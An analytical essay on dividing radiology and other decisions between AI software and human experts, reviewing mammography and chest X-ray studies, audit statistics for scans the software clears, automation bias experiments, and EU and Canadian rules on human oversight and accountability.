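A hospital that wants to use the machine without giving up human readings can instead show the expert the machine's prediction on every case. In theory she can't do worse, because she can ignore it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with 227 professional radiologists and found that the predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. Pranav Rajpurkar, a coauthor of the paper, also proposed the framework that includes the case allocation model, with Eric Topol.

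The radiologists judged chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's health system. For each possible finding, they estimated a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. They always saw the X-ray, sometimes with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. Some radiologists judged the same patients with and without the predictions, usually at least two weeks apart. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues used the average judgement of five experienced chest radiologists as the right answer. The results therefore measure agreement with those five radiologists, who may be wrong about a patient.

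The main analysis covers two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities around the heart. The machine alone was more accurate on these than 78% of the radiologists. A statistically optimal combination of a radiologist's judgement and the machine's prediction would have been more accurate than 86% of them, so working together could have improved accuracy. When the radiologists saw the machine's predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the machine's shrank by 18%, but their accuracy stayed the same and they took about 4% longer. The clinical history, which the machine was not given, did reduce their average error, by 4%.

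The average combines two opposite effects. In this experiment, seeing the machine's predictions helped radiologists when the machine was confident that a finding was absent, and made them do worse when it was unsure. This counts against the objection that separation leaves the expert without help on the hardest cases, since those are largely the cases on which the machine is unsure.

To explain the harm, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists changed their minds. It works with odds, meaning the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

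$$\log(\text{final odds}) = b \cdot \log(\text{machine's evidence}) + d \cdot \log(\text{own odds}).$$

The machine's evidence is the factor by which its prediction should multiply the odds. Someone who combined the two sources perfectly would have $b = d = 1$. The best-fitting values were $b = 0.26$ and $d = 0.88$, so the radiologists gave the machine's evidence about a quarter of the weight they should have. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a finding at 20%, and the machine's prediction should multiply the odds by ten. If the two sources were independent, she should raise her estimate to 71%. With the estimated weights, she raises it to only about 35%.

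Giving the machine's prediction too little weight makes it less useful but can't make it harmful. The harm comes from a second mistake, treating the prediction as new evidence when it is based on the same image the radiologist has read. Suppose a finding is present in 10% of patients. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance at 40%, and the machine puts it at 30%. The machine's figure is well above the usual 10%, but probably because of the shadow she has already taken into account. If it adds anything, it should lower her estimate slightly. If she counts the shadow twice, she raises her estimate instead. The radiologists in the experiment did this on average. When the machine's prediction was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised their probabilities, where correct reasoning would have lowered them.

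Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should decide each case. For each level of the machine's prediction, they compared the machine alone, the radiologist alone and the radiologist with the prediction, and chose the option with the lowest value of

$$m \cdot V + C.$$

$V$ is the expected harm from wrong decisions, in units of one missed diagnosis, $m$ is the cost of a missed diagnosis in dollars, and $C$ is the cost of the radiologist's time. If radiologists combined information perfectly, the best policy would let the machine decide the cases on which it was confident and give radiologists the rest, along with its predictions. Given how radiologists actually behaved, the best policy assigned most cases either to the machine alone or to the radiologist alone. The argument for this full separation of responsibilities doesn't depend on saving time, because seeing the machine's predictions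 made some of the radiologists' decisions worse.

This is probably the best evidence in favour of the design, but it comes from a calculation, because nobody ran the divided workflow. The radiologists who read without predictions had an ordinary mix of patients, and might have behaved differently if they had seen only cases the AI had deferred to them. About 60% had used AI in radiology before, but their introduction to this tool was short, with fifty example patients. The effect also varied widely between people, and 48% of the radiologists improved with the predictions. Agarwal and colleagues found that many more cases would go to radiologists with AI assistance if the radiologists combined the information correctly. The result therefore supports separation as long as experts are bad at using advice, and better training could weaken that support.

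In *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, Rastogi, Liu and colleagues list ways in which people and models can differ, including the information they have, the experience they learn from and the goals they pursue. They criticise experiments in which nobody had a reason to expect the two to complement each other, such as those that give untrained online workers a task for specialists. Such differences make a division useful only if the expert is better on some cases, the machine is better on others, and the deferral policy can distinguish between them. A policy based only on the image can hardly do that when the radiologist's advantage comes from knowing the patient's history.

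### Mammograms that a machine would have cleared

Most of the clinical evidence on the first premise comes from breast screening, and in almost all of it a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. The largest study of AI in routine screening, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), analysed 461,818 women at 12 sites in Germany. For 260,739 of them, at least one of the two radiologists used a viewer with AI support. The viewer tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious examinations to be harmless, it displayed a "safety net" warning prompting her to look again. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without, and they recalled women for further tests at about the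 same rate.

In the AI group, the software tagged 154,891 examinations as normal, and radiologists still read all of them. They recalled 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers, or one for every 95 recalls, compared with one for every seven in the AI group as a whole. Reading these scans thus caused a lot of worry and led to very few diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues recalculated the results as if nobody had read any tagged scan. Detection was still 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls were 15% lower.

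Much of this gain may have come from the safety net rather than from the division of cases. Radiologists diagnosed 204 cancers after accepting a warning from the safety net, or about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, while the whole difference between the groups was 1.0 per 1,000. The warnings helped radiologists with cases they were deciding themselves, so they belong to a different design. A hospital that only cleared the tagged scans would miss the 20 cancers and gain none of the 204. The German figures do suggest that the loss from clearing would be small.

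Even the figure of 20 may be too low. In the comparison group, the software also sorted the scans, but neither radiologist filed a report in the AI viewer. Radiologists in that group found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software rated normal, nearly twice the rate in the AI group. The tag may have made radiologists in the AI group look less carefully. The groups may also have differed from the start, because radiologists chose whether to use the viewer for each examination, and some used it for the tagged scans and then switched to other software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues corrected their main results for this habit, but these raw counts are uncorrected. Cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed will appear only in later follow-up.

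The Norwegian study used a later version of the same software on a larger and older set of records, 1,017,208 examinations from 2004 to 2021. Two radiologists had originally read each examination without AI. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues calculated how many of the cancers found at screening would have been among the scans with the lowest scores. The last column of the table, calculated from their counts, shows the additional cancers that could be missed each time the machine is given a larger share of the scans.

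| Share of scans cleared | Screening-detected cancers among them | One such cancer per how many additional cleared scans |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 (0.4%) | 24,200 |
| 70% | 107 (1.8%) | 2,400 |
| 80% | 200 (3.4%) | 1,100 |
| 90% | 423 (7.1%) | 460 |

The machine can clear the first half of the scans with very few cancers lost, but the rate of loss rises quickly after that. At 70% coverage, it clears an average of about 6,700 scans for each cancer lost, but only about 2,400 for each cancer lost among the scans between 50% and 70%. A programme that looked only at the average would not see this increase.

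If nobody had read the lowest-scoring 70%, the programme's sensitivity would have fallen from 76.7% to 75.3%. To make up for this, radiologists would have had to find 9% (107) of the 1,187 cancers they had missed among the other scans. In San Francisco they would have had to find 23%, a far harder target, even though the machine cleared only half as many scans. The studies aren't fully comparable, because the Norwegian one counted missed cancers over two years and the American one over one. But the gap suggests that software built to clear normal scans can be much better at it than a general risk model, so the San Francisco numbers probably understate what current products can do.

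For 12 of the 107 women, both radiologists had given a score of at least 3 on a five-point scale, meaning that both had seen a finding of at least intermediate suspicion, so not all of the 107 were borderline cases. Ordinary reading caught those 12 cancers comfortably, and a policy of leaving the scans unread would have missed them. The software could also have pointed out cancers that people had missed. The 1% of examinations with the highest scores included 96 cancers that neither radiologist had marked for discussion and that came to light later. A high score is not yet a diagnosis, though, and in 21 other cases in this top group, radiologists had recalled the woman and still not found the cancer.

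The Norwegian calculation takes the radiologists' past decisions on the remaining 30% of scans as given, so it can test the first premise but must assume the second, as must most simulations of this kind. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies with about a million examinations. Across the five studies in which software sorted mammograms by risk, screening with the software found as many cancers as conventional reading (ratio 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.07), with 11% fewer women recalled.

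In four of the five studies, the software cleared some scans with no human reading, but all four were simulations on past examinations. Three found slightly fewer cancers than the original readers had, 1,072 in total compared with 1,091. The fourth found more, 2,508 compared with 2,439, but in its design the software also recalled the women with the highest scores by itself. Sossavi and colleagues note that each study had set its threshold to preserve the sensitivity of the existing programme, so the close match is partly a result of the study designs. The reduction in readings varied more, from 19% to 63%.

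Dividing the scans between AI and radiologists can also avoid work that arises when both read every scan. Several programmes in the same review tested AI as a replacement for one of the two readers on every scan. This halves the radiologists' initial readings, but the AI and the remaining radiologist often disagree, and somebody has to settle the disagreements. In two large simulations, the number of cases to settle rose to about four times the original level. Letting AI clear low-risk scans alone doesn't create this extra work, because those scans have no second reader.

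The randomised evidence is about a milder policy. The Swedish MASAI trial sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. An early analysis covered about 80,000 women. According to Sossavi and colleagues, radiologists found 244 cancers and recalled 861 women in the AI group, compared with 203 cancers and 817 recalls in the control group, and did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. A later analysis found that the additional cancers were mainly small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. These results are impressive, but at least one radiologist still read every woman's mammogram. They show that a second reader adds little on low-risk scans, but not that the first adds little. The AI group's radiologists also saw the software's marks on the more suspicious scans, so the trial can't separate the effect of sorting from the effect of advice.

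ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, comes closer to testing screening without a human reader, although people again read every scan. Two radiologists and the software judged the mammograms of the same 55,581 women. Using the software alone would have detected 4.43 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 4.50 for the two radiologists, and would have led to about half as many recalls. This supports a strong form of the first premise, because the software performed about as well as the radiologists across all the scans, not only the easy ones.

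The same is true of the trial of partially autonomous screening and of the Finnish study of ChestLink. Without those human readings, nobody could have counted the software's mistakes. ChestLink nevertheless has European approval to clear X-rays without a radiologist.

Breast radiologists have not gone as far. In the European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations, published in *ESR Essentials*, Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) write that AI is likely to benefit mammography screening and could at least partly replace one of two readers. But they describe all current products as optional aids whose findings a radiologist may overrule without giving a reason, and they ask for close monitoring of any programme that introduces these products. Mammogram readers in a British survey cited by Sossavi and colleagues had a similar view, favouring partial replacement of one reader and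 rejecting full automation.

There is therefore strong evidence that the machine would wrongly clear few cancers, but almost none on how well radiologists would read the remaining scans. Further simulation cannot fill that gap, because the radiologists in the old records were reading ordinary scans in an ordinary order.

### What the saved time is worth

Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) tested the third premise in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, using figures from all 16 breast centres in Norway, which screened about 247,000 women in 2024. The premise seems obvious because radiologists are scarce and the machine reduces their work, but reading the screening mammograms took up only 6.5 of the centres' 70.7 full-time radiologist positions that year, or 9%. The rest of the radiologists' time went to discussing doubtful scans, examining the women they had recalled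 and treating patients who came with symptoms.

The median time to read a mammogram was 25 seconds, but Hovda and colleagues allowed a full minute to be safe. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would save about 3.3 positions nationwide. If AI instead cleared 70% of the scans with no human reading, it would save both readings of each of those scans, or about 4.6 positions, which is 6% of the radiologists' total work.

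Even that is probably too high, because the scans a machine can clear are the ones people read fastest. In the German study, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. The tagged examinations made up 59% of the AI group but only about 46% of the reading time. In the example with 10,000 scans, 60% fewer readings would therefore cut reading hours by somewhat less than 60%.

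The number of recalls matters more than the number of readings. Each recalled woman takes about an hour of a radiologist's time, so at the Norwegian recall rate of 3.2%, recalls take up 6.2 positions, nearly as much as all the reading. If clearing the low-risk scans reduced recalls by 15%, as in the German recalculation, Norway would save about another 0.9 positions, and some 1,200 healthy women a year would be spared a frightening letter. But recalls could also rise, because a radiologist who knows that a machine has already removed the easy scans might well recall the remaining women more readily. Hovda and colleagues calculated that a recall rate of 5.5% would take up 10.8 positions, and the additional 4.6 would cancel everything Norway had saved by leaving 70% of the scans unread.

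Dividing the cases also brings costs, such as licences, computer systems, local testing and continuing quality control. Radiologists do part of this work, which uses some of the time the hospital is trying to save. Stricter checks on the kept cases take more of their time.

The balance could be much better outside Norwegian breast centres. A department that reads chest X-rays all day has more to gain from clearing normal ones, and where patients wait weeks for a report, faster reading has value beyond the working hours it saves. Bernstein and colleagues cite a study in which the workload of radiologists on call for an emergency department quadrupled between 2006 and 2020. A hospital under that pressure may not be able to give every image a careful human reading, and the realistic alternative to the machine could be a tired radiologist at the end of a night shift.

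## Oversight of the cases that no expert sees

Banerjee and colleagues blame the loss of oversight on anchoring, in which experts rely too heavily on the AI's output. Under selective automation, radiologists can't anchor on the reports for cases the AI keeps, because they never see them. Oversight of individual decisions is still absent, since the system is designed so that nobody reviews these cases, however alert the staff are. People can still try to oversee the system as a whole.

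Of the three parts of oversight (noticing, understanding and correcting), correcting is weakened least at that level. A hospital can lower the threshold, exclude a type of patient or switch the software off, provided it still employs enough radiologists to read every scan the next morning. If it has stored the images, it can also re-examine the scans that the software cleared, although this will be too late for some of the women.

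People can still partly understand how the software behaves when no expert sees the cases. Engineers can test it on as many past scans as they like. But a hospital that knows of three missed cancers can hardly tell whether they share a cause, such as a shortcut like the chest tubes that misled the models of Jones and colleagues.

Noticing is the hardest part, and the other two depend on it.

### Why the errors stay hidden

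A hospital can compare the machine's score with a radiologist's judgement only on deferred scans, because no radiologist reads the scans the machine keeps. Once a programme stops having radiologists read cleared scans, it can no longer use their judgements to check whether the error rate from its trials still holds.

After a mammogram is cleared, a cancer may be found only much later, when the woman notices a lump or comes to her next screening. Bernstein and colleagues counted cancers diagnosed within 12 months and acknowledge that some may have been found after that. Someone also has to review the old image to decide whether a late diagnosis means the screening missed a cancer, because the tumour may not have been visible at the time.

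In other fields, no one ever learns whether some decisions were right. A bank that refuses a loan doesn't learn whether the applicant would have repaid it, and an immigration office that refuses a visa doesn't learn whether the visitor would have gone home on time. Outcomes are visible only for approvals, which statisticians call the *selective labels* problem. A machine that refuses applicants on its own could therefore become much worse at it without the bank's records showing the mistakes.

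People also make errors that go unnoticed, as the cancers that Norwegian radiologists missed show. One reason to hold software to a stricter standard is that radiologists make different mistakes from each other, while a given version of a program makes the same mistake in every hospital that uses it. The shared mistake is also easier to correct everywhere, but only after someone has found it.

### What an audit can find

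The obvious remedy is for a radiologist to check a random sample of the cleared scans. In the earlier example with 10,000 mammograms, the machine cleared 6,000, of which 3 showed cancer, a rate of 0.05%. Suppose a radiologist checks 300 of them and never makes a mistake. If $r$ is the share of cleared scans that are misses and $n$ is the number she checks, the chance that she finds none is

$$(1-r)^n.$$

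If the rate is 0.05%, a sample of 300 scans has an 86% chance of containing no misses. The hospital should therefore expect to find none, and this result proves little. Even at a rate of 1%, a sample of 300 would contain no misses about one time in twenty, so the hospital can conclude with the usual 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. At that rate, there would be 60 missed cancers among the 6,000 scans, out of 100 cancers in the whole group.

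If a software update raised the rate tenfold, to 30 missed cancers in 6,000, the check would still find none of them 22% of the time. The table compares larger samples.

| Scans checked | Chance of finding none at 0.05% | Chance of finding none at 0.5% | Highest plausible rate if none found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 86% | 22% | 1% |
| 600 | 74% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1,500 | 47% | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| 3,000 | 22% | almost zero | 0.1% |

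With 600 scans, the hospital would very probably find a miss after a tenfold rise in the miss rate. But it would also find one about a quarter of the time when the rate hadn't changed, so a single miss would be hard to interpret. A sample of 3,000 would show the difference clearly, but experts would have to read half the scans that the division was meant to spare them. Ten hospitals with the same software could instead check 300 scans each and pool the results. The combined 3,000 would be enough to detect a fault in the software itself, though not a problem with one hospital's scanner.

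Radiologists would also miss some of the cancers in an audit. In the San Francisco records, they had found 30 of the 49 cancers that Mirai would have cleared at its lower threshold. At that detection rate, an audit of 300 scans would find no cancers 40% of the time, even if the error rate rose tenfold. Radiologists had also recalled about 6% of the healthy women Mirai would have cleared. If they did the same in an audit, each audit would recall about 18 healthy women for further tests, and at the usual error rate only about one audit in eleven would find a cancer.

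A hospital can learn more from the same number of readings by choosing scans on which a mistake is more likely. Bernstein and colleagues give counts for each level of Mirai's score. Of the 41,127 scans below the lower threshold, the 7,561 closest to it included 18 of the 49 cancers, or one in 420. The 11,287 with the lowest scores included only 3, or about one in 3,800. An audit of the scans just below the threshold would include twice as many cancers per reading as a random sample. But it would miss mistakes on the scans the machine rates as safest, which may be the ones nobody has thought of. Sampling every level of the score, with more scans from the riskier levels, covers both kinds of mistake. The hospital can still estimate the overall rate of mistakes if it knows what share of each level it sampled.

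Another approach is to run 100 mammograms with known cancers through the software. In the example, the machine clears 3 of every 100 cancers, and after a tenfold rise it would clear 30. That difference is easy to see in such a test but hard to see among thousands of healthy scans. Suitable mammograms are hard to get. Old images can't show how well the software works with a new scanner. Recent images mostly show cancers that radiologists found, and under selective automation radiologists find only cancers that the machine has deferred. The machine would get a perfect score on these because it has already deferred them all, so the hospital needs mammograms of cancers that were found in other ways.

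A programme can link its cleared scans to a cancer registry and count every diagnosed cancer among all 6,000 women without asking a radiologist to read anything. A rise from 3 cases to 30 would be obvious, but the count comes late. If the programme clears 6,000 scans a year and the registry takes two years to reveal the change, the machine will have cleared 54 additional cancers in the meantime.

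Some warnings come sooner because they don't depend on a diagnosis. If software that cleared 60% of scans last month clears 70% this month, something has changed, and the hospital can investigate the same day. This check would miss a fault that made the software clear the wrong scans without changing the share it cleared.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, most AI medical devices are high-risk because an outside body has to assess them before sale. The category also includes stand-alone uses such as migration and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

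These obligations do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives their start dates as 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A stand-alone system already on the market before 2 December 2027 is covered only if someone substantially modifies it, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Taylor Wessing says that a pending reform of medical device law could leave the AI Act only a limited role in hospitals.

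The current wording of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to monitor the system, detect anomalies, interpret its output and stop it. They must also be able to override or reverse its output "in any particular situation".

A strictly divided workflow can satisfy most of Article 14, because only one of its paragraphs requires people to check every case. That paragraph covers remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where in general at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The absence of this check from the other paragraphs looks deliberate. The Act's preamble on oversight, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, refers to a system's functioning and its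 impacts over its lifecycle, which also fits supervision of the whole system.

The words "in any particular situation" are harder to satisfy, because a radiologist can't reverse a decision she doesn't know about. A hospital could store every cleared image, give a human reading to any patient or doctor who asks for one, and decide in advance which kinds of patient the software may not clear. Whether that is enough will depend on how regulators test oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A hospital with a named overseer, a manual and a stop button would do well on a checklist, but if a regulator inserted faulty clearances as a test, the overseer would catch almost none of them.

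Article 14 also requires overseers to be aware of automation bias, particularly with systems that make recommendations and leave the decision to people. Selective advice fits this description, so the article still applies to a hospital where a radiologist makes every decision.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, is stricter. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this as a general prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it. There are three exceptions:

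- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- a law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

The limits are even stricter for decisions based on health data, where the hospital needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

In the CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score was already a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, because a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

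Under selective automation, a case that the AI keeps is automated by definition. It is less clear whether a normal report on a mammogram counts as a decision with significant effects. It may count, because the report ends the examination, a mistake could be fatal, and the Court interprets "decision" broadly. But the SCHUFA judgment was about refusals of credit, and a correct all-clear changes little for the patient. A careful programme would ask for explicit consent or wait for a specific law.

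The judgment also matters for selective advice, because the software's score could count as the decision if radiologists nearly always followed it, even though a person signed the report. But the Court relied partly on SCHUFA and the lender being separate organisations, so its reasoning may not apply to a hospital that runs its own software.

Article 22 can require an organisation to provide human intervention when someone asks for it, which protects some people much better than others. Someone refused a loan knows it and can contest the decision, but a woman wrongly given the all-clear has no reason to ask for a second look.

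These rules may change. The European Commission has proposed moving Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups. The member states dropped that change in their first draft, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). They agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but talks can't start until the European Parliament agrees its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing article applies until the two sides reach an agreement.

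### Canada's directive and its visa triage

Canada has a clearer rule for its federal departments. The Treasury Board's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019, sorts decisions into four levels by their likely impact. As first issued, it allowed a system to decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels and required a person to make the final decision at the two higher ones. Strict division is therefore acceptable only for lower-impact decisions. Banerjee and colleagues cite the directive among legal frameworks that increasingly require humans to be in control at all times, but it fits that description only at the two higher levels. The department that wants to use a system also answers the questionnaire that determines the system's level.

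The Canadian immigration department divides applications for visitor visas in a similar way. It began testing the system in 2018 on online applications from China and India, and in 2022 extended it to all applications from outside Canada. To get a visa, a person must qualify as a visitor (*eligibility*) and have nothing, such as a criminal record, that rules her out (*admissibility*). According to the department's published impact assessment, the system automatically approves eligibility for applications it classifies as routine, and officers assess eligibility for the rest. An officer checks admissibility and makes the final decision on every application. The system can't refuse anyone, and the assessment places it at the second of the four levels.

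This is selective automation of one question, eligibility, in a process where a person still opens every file. An officer who notices something odd in a routine application can act on it, but isn't instructed to reassess eligibility. The machine's mistakes on the cases it decides are approvals that an officer would have refused, so no applicant will complain about them. The department could estimate how common these mistakes are by having officers assess a random sample of routine applications in the usual way, although this would measure agreement with officers, who may themselves be wrong.

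Applicants whom the machine doesn't approve wait longer, and officers can still refuse them. Because the machine learned from officers' earlier decisions, applicants who resemble people refused in the past are less likely to get the quick approval. An audit of the cases the machine kept would never reveal this, because the people affected are all in the deferred cases.

Allowing the machine only to approve makes sense for visas, loans and benefits, where applicants want approval and a wrong refusal harms them most. It doesn't give the same protection in cancer screening, where everyone hopes for a "normal" result, but giving one to a woman with cancer is the most harmful mistake the software can make.

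### When supervising the system is enough

Defenders of dividing cases can reply that society already relies on many processes in which nobody reviews every result. Hospital laboratories release many routine blood results automatically, and staff check the analyser by running samples whose contents they know. If the process is sound, reviewing every result adds little. The argument is stronger if reviewers mostly accept a machine's decisions, because removing their review then loses less than it seems to.

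Bernstein and colleagues suggest how a regulator might do this for mammograms. A practice would first run the software on its own past scans. It would also need an experiment in which radiologists read scans with and without the software at different thresholds. The regulator could then set the threshold so that the software causes no net increase in missed cancers. Bernstein and colleagues also call for standards for monitoring the software's performance once it is in use.

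The laboratory has advantages that a screening programme lacks. Its staff know what the control sample contains, they get the result within minutes, and they can often repeat a doubtful test on the patient's blood. People can supervise a system instead of reviewing each case when they find out the right answer for nearly all the cases it kept, and find out quickly, before a mistake has done lasting damage. Document processing often meets these conditions. If software misreads the amount on an invoice, the supplier will probably complain within weeks, and the company can pay the difference.

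Breast screening only partly meets the conditions. A good national cancer registry will eventually record most of the missed cancers, but the delay may harm the women who have them. The case for supervision is strongest when the programme starts with a low threshold, checks samples across many hospitals, and raises the threshold only after the registry data have come in. Automated refusals of loans or visas fail the conditions almost completely, because their outcomes remain unknown. A bank could learn some of these outcomes by approving a small random share of the applicants its software would have refused, and accepting the losses.

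The average result can also be good even when results for a small group are poor. Suppose 100 of the 6,000 cleared scans come from women with breast implants, and the software can't detect cancer behind an implant. A random audit of 300 scans would include about five of these women, and probably none with cancer. To find the problem, someone has to suspect it and examine that group separately.

### Who answers for a missed case

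If a radiologist misses a tumour, the patient can ask the person who read the image and signed the report, and that person can try to explain what they saw. When software clears a scan without a radiologist reading it, no doctor has made a decision about that patient. Many people made decisions about the system, including the engineers who trained the model, whoever chose the threshold, and the manager who accepted the expected number of missed cancers.

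*Article 26* of the EU's AI Act sets out the duties of the *deployer*, the organisation that uses a high-risk system. A hospital using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and it must monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend its use and inform the maker and the authorities. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for an appropriate period of at least six months. Six months would be far too short for breast screening, because a missed cancer can take two years to come to light. By then, a hospital that had deleted its logs might be unable to show which score the scan received or which version of the software cleared it.

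Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when a system makes or helps make decisions about them, but only for the stand-alone uses. Deployers would have to tell a visa applicant in the EU about the system, but the article would not require them to tell a woman whose mammogram no human looked at. The GDPR would give her the right to be told if the all-clear counted as an automated decision.

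The person in charge of oversight is easy to blame for a mistake because her name is in the file, but she never saw the scan and could not have caught it. It would be fairer to hold her responsible for what she could see, such as a sudden rise in the share of cleared scans or an audit that nobody carried out. A named person should also be responsible for choosing the threshold, since whoever sets it is deciding roughly how many cancers the programme will miss.

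When a decision involves two organisations, it can also happen that neither takes responsibility for it. In the SCHUFA case, SCHUFA said that lenders made the decisions, but a lender generally could not explain a score because it didn't have the details of how the score was produced. The CJEU saw a risk of a gap in legal protection and avoided it by treating the score itself as a decision. A hospital that buys software without knowing how it produces its scores is in much the same position as the lender.

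Compensation is harder still, because a claim against the maker normally requires a defect in the product. If the maker has stated a false negative rate of 0.2%, it can argue that the product is performing as specified when it misses one abnormal X-ray in 500. The hospital can argue that it followed the instructions and monitored the results, and the radiologists can argue that they never received the image. All of them may be right, which would leave the patient with nobody to claim from, even though the people running the programme knew from the start that the software would miss some patients. A programme could avoid this by accepting liability in advance for every case its software clears and paying claims from the money it saves.

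## Why reviewers tend to accept the machine's decisions

A hospital that doesn't want software to issue reports alone can have a radiologist confirm them. She opens a list of X-rays that the software has marked as normal, looks at each one and signs. A person now decides every case, but this protects patients only if she notices when the software is wrong. Banerjee and colleagues doubt that she would. Their argument has five steps:

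1. The expert sees what the machine has decided.
2. People who have seen one answer tend to rely on it and look into few alternatives.
3. When the answer comes from a machine, they trust it even more and disregard their own opinion.
4. The expert therefore lets the machine's decisions stand, including the bad ones.
5. Human oversight is then lost, although a person is still formally in charge.

Step 1 excludes strict selective automation, so the argument applies to selective advice and to *nominal sign-off*, where the machine decides and a person must approve the result. It can also apply to an audit. A radiologist who knows that the software has cleared all the scans she is reading may expect to find nothing, so a careful hospital would mix them with other scans and hide the software's result.

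The charge matters to regulators because of step 5. Banerjee and colleagues cite Green (2022) for the claim that governments increasingly require human oversight of AI in high-stakes work. If reviewers accept nearly all of the AI's decisions, a hospital can meet such a requirement on paper by paying someone to sign them.

In most experiments that demonstrate automation bias, the human makes every decision. Leaving every decision to the human therefore can't be enough to prevent the bias, although Banerjee and colleagues expect it to be in their own proposal.

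### Anchoring, automation bias and complacency

*Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (Collins, 2025) describes the classic experiment on *anchoring*, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 guessed 25%, and those who saw 65 guessed 45%, although the number on the wheel was unrelated to the answer.

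*Automation bias* means following a machine's output instead of doing one's own checking. It leads to two kinds of error. A reviewer makes a *commission error* when she acts on a wrong output, and an *omission error* when she misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. *Complacency* means checking the machine's work less often or less closely than its error rate and the stakes call for, usually because the machine has been reliable so far. A complacent reviewer can go months without making a mistake if the machine makes none.

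All three can end with the same signature on the same wrong report, so it takes more than the final decision to distinguish them.

| | What the reviewer does | Behaviour that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | She examines the image, but her estimate stays too close to the one she saw. | An arbitrary number, or a colleague's, pulls her estimate just as far. |
| Automation bias | She puts the machine's answer in place of her own check. | She accepts a wrong answer from a machine that she would have questioned from a person. |
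| Complacency | She checks too little. | She opens fewer images or looks at them more briefly, even when the machine is right. |

Step 3 of the argument requires people to trust machines more than they trust other people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues that casts doubt on this. People had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whichever label it carried. If that holds generally, a second human reader who can see her colleague's opinion runs a similar risk of being misled.

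### What experts do when the machine is wrong

In the best-known test with radiologists, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestion was always right for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. It was wrong for 12 of the next 40. The last column of the table combines the two rates, assuming 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones.

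| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Someone who copied every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time. The less experienced radiologists did worse than that (last column), because they followed most of the wrong suggestions and also rejected about a fifth of the right ones.

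*Diagnostic Imaging*, a trade magazine, points out that nobody in the study read the mammograms without suggestions. The drop of 60 percentage points among inexperienced radiologists therefore reflects both the harm from wrong suggestions and the help from right ones. A review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that the AI system was simulated and that the figures don't carry over directly to practice. Software that was wrong on 30% of mammograms would be unlikely to reach a hospital.

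*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested real software and compared the same readers' results with and without it. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided. Six weeks later they read them again with software that marks suspicious areas. Forty of the mammograms showed cancer, and the software failed to detect it in 14 of them. Unaided, the median reader found 71% of those 14 cancers, or about ten. With the software, the median fell to 39%, or five to six.

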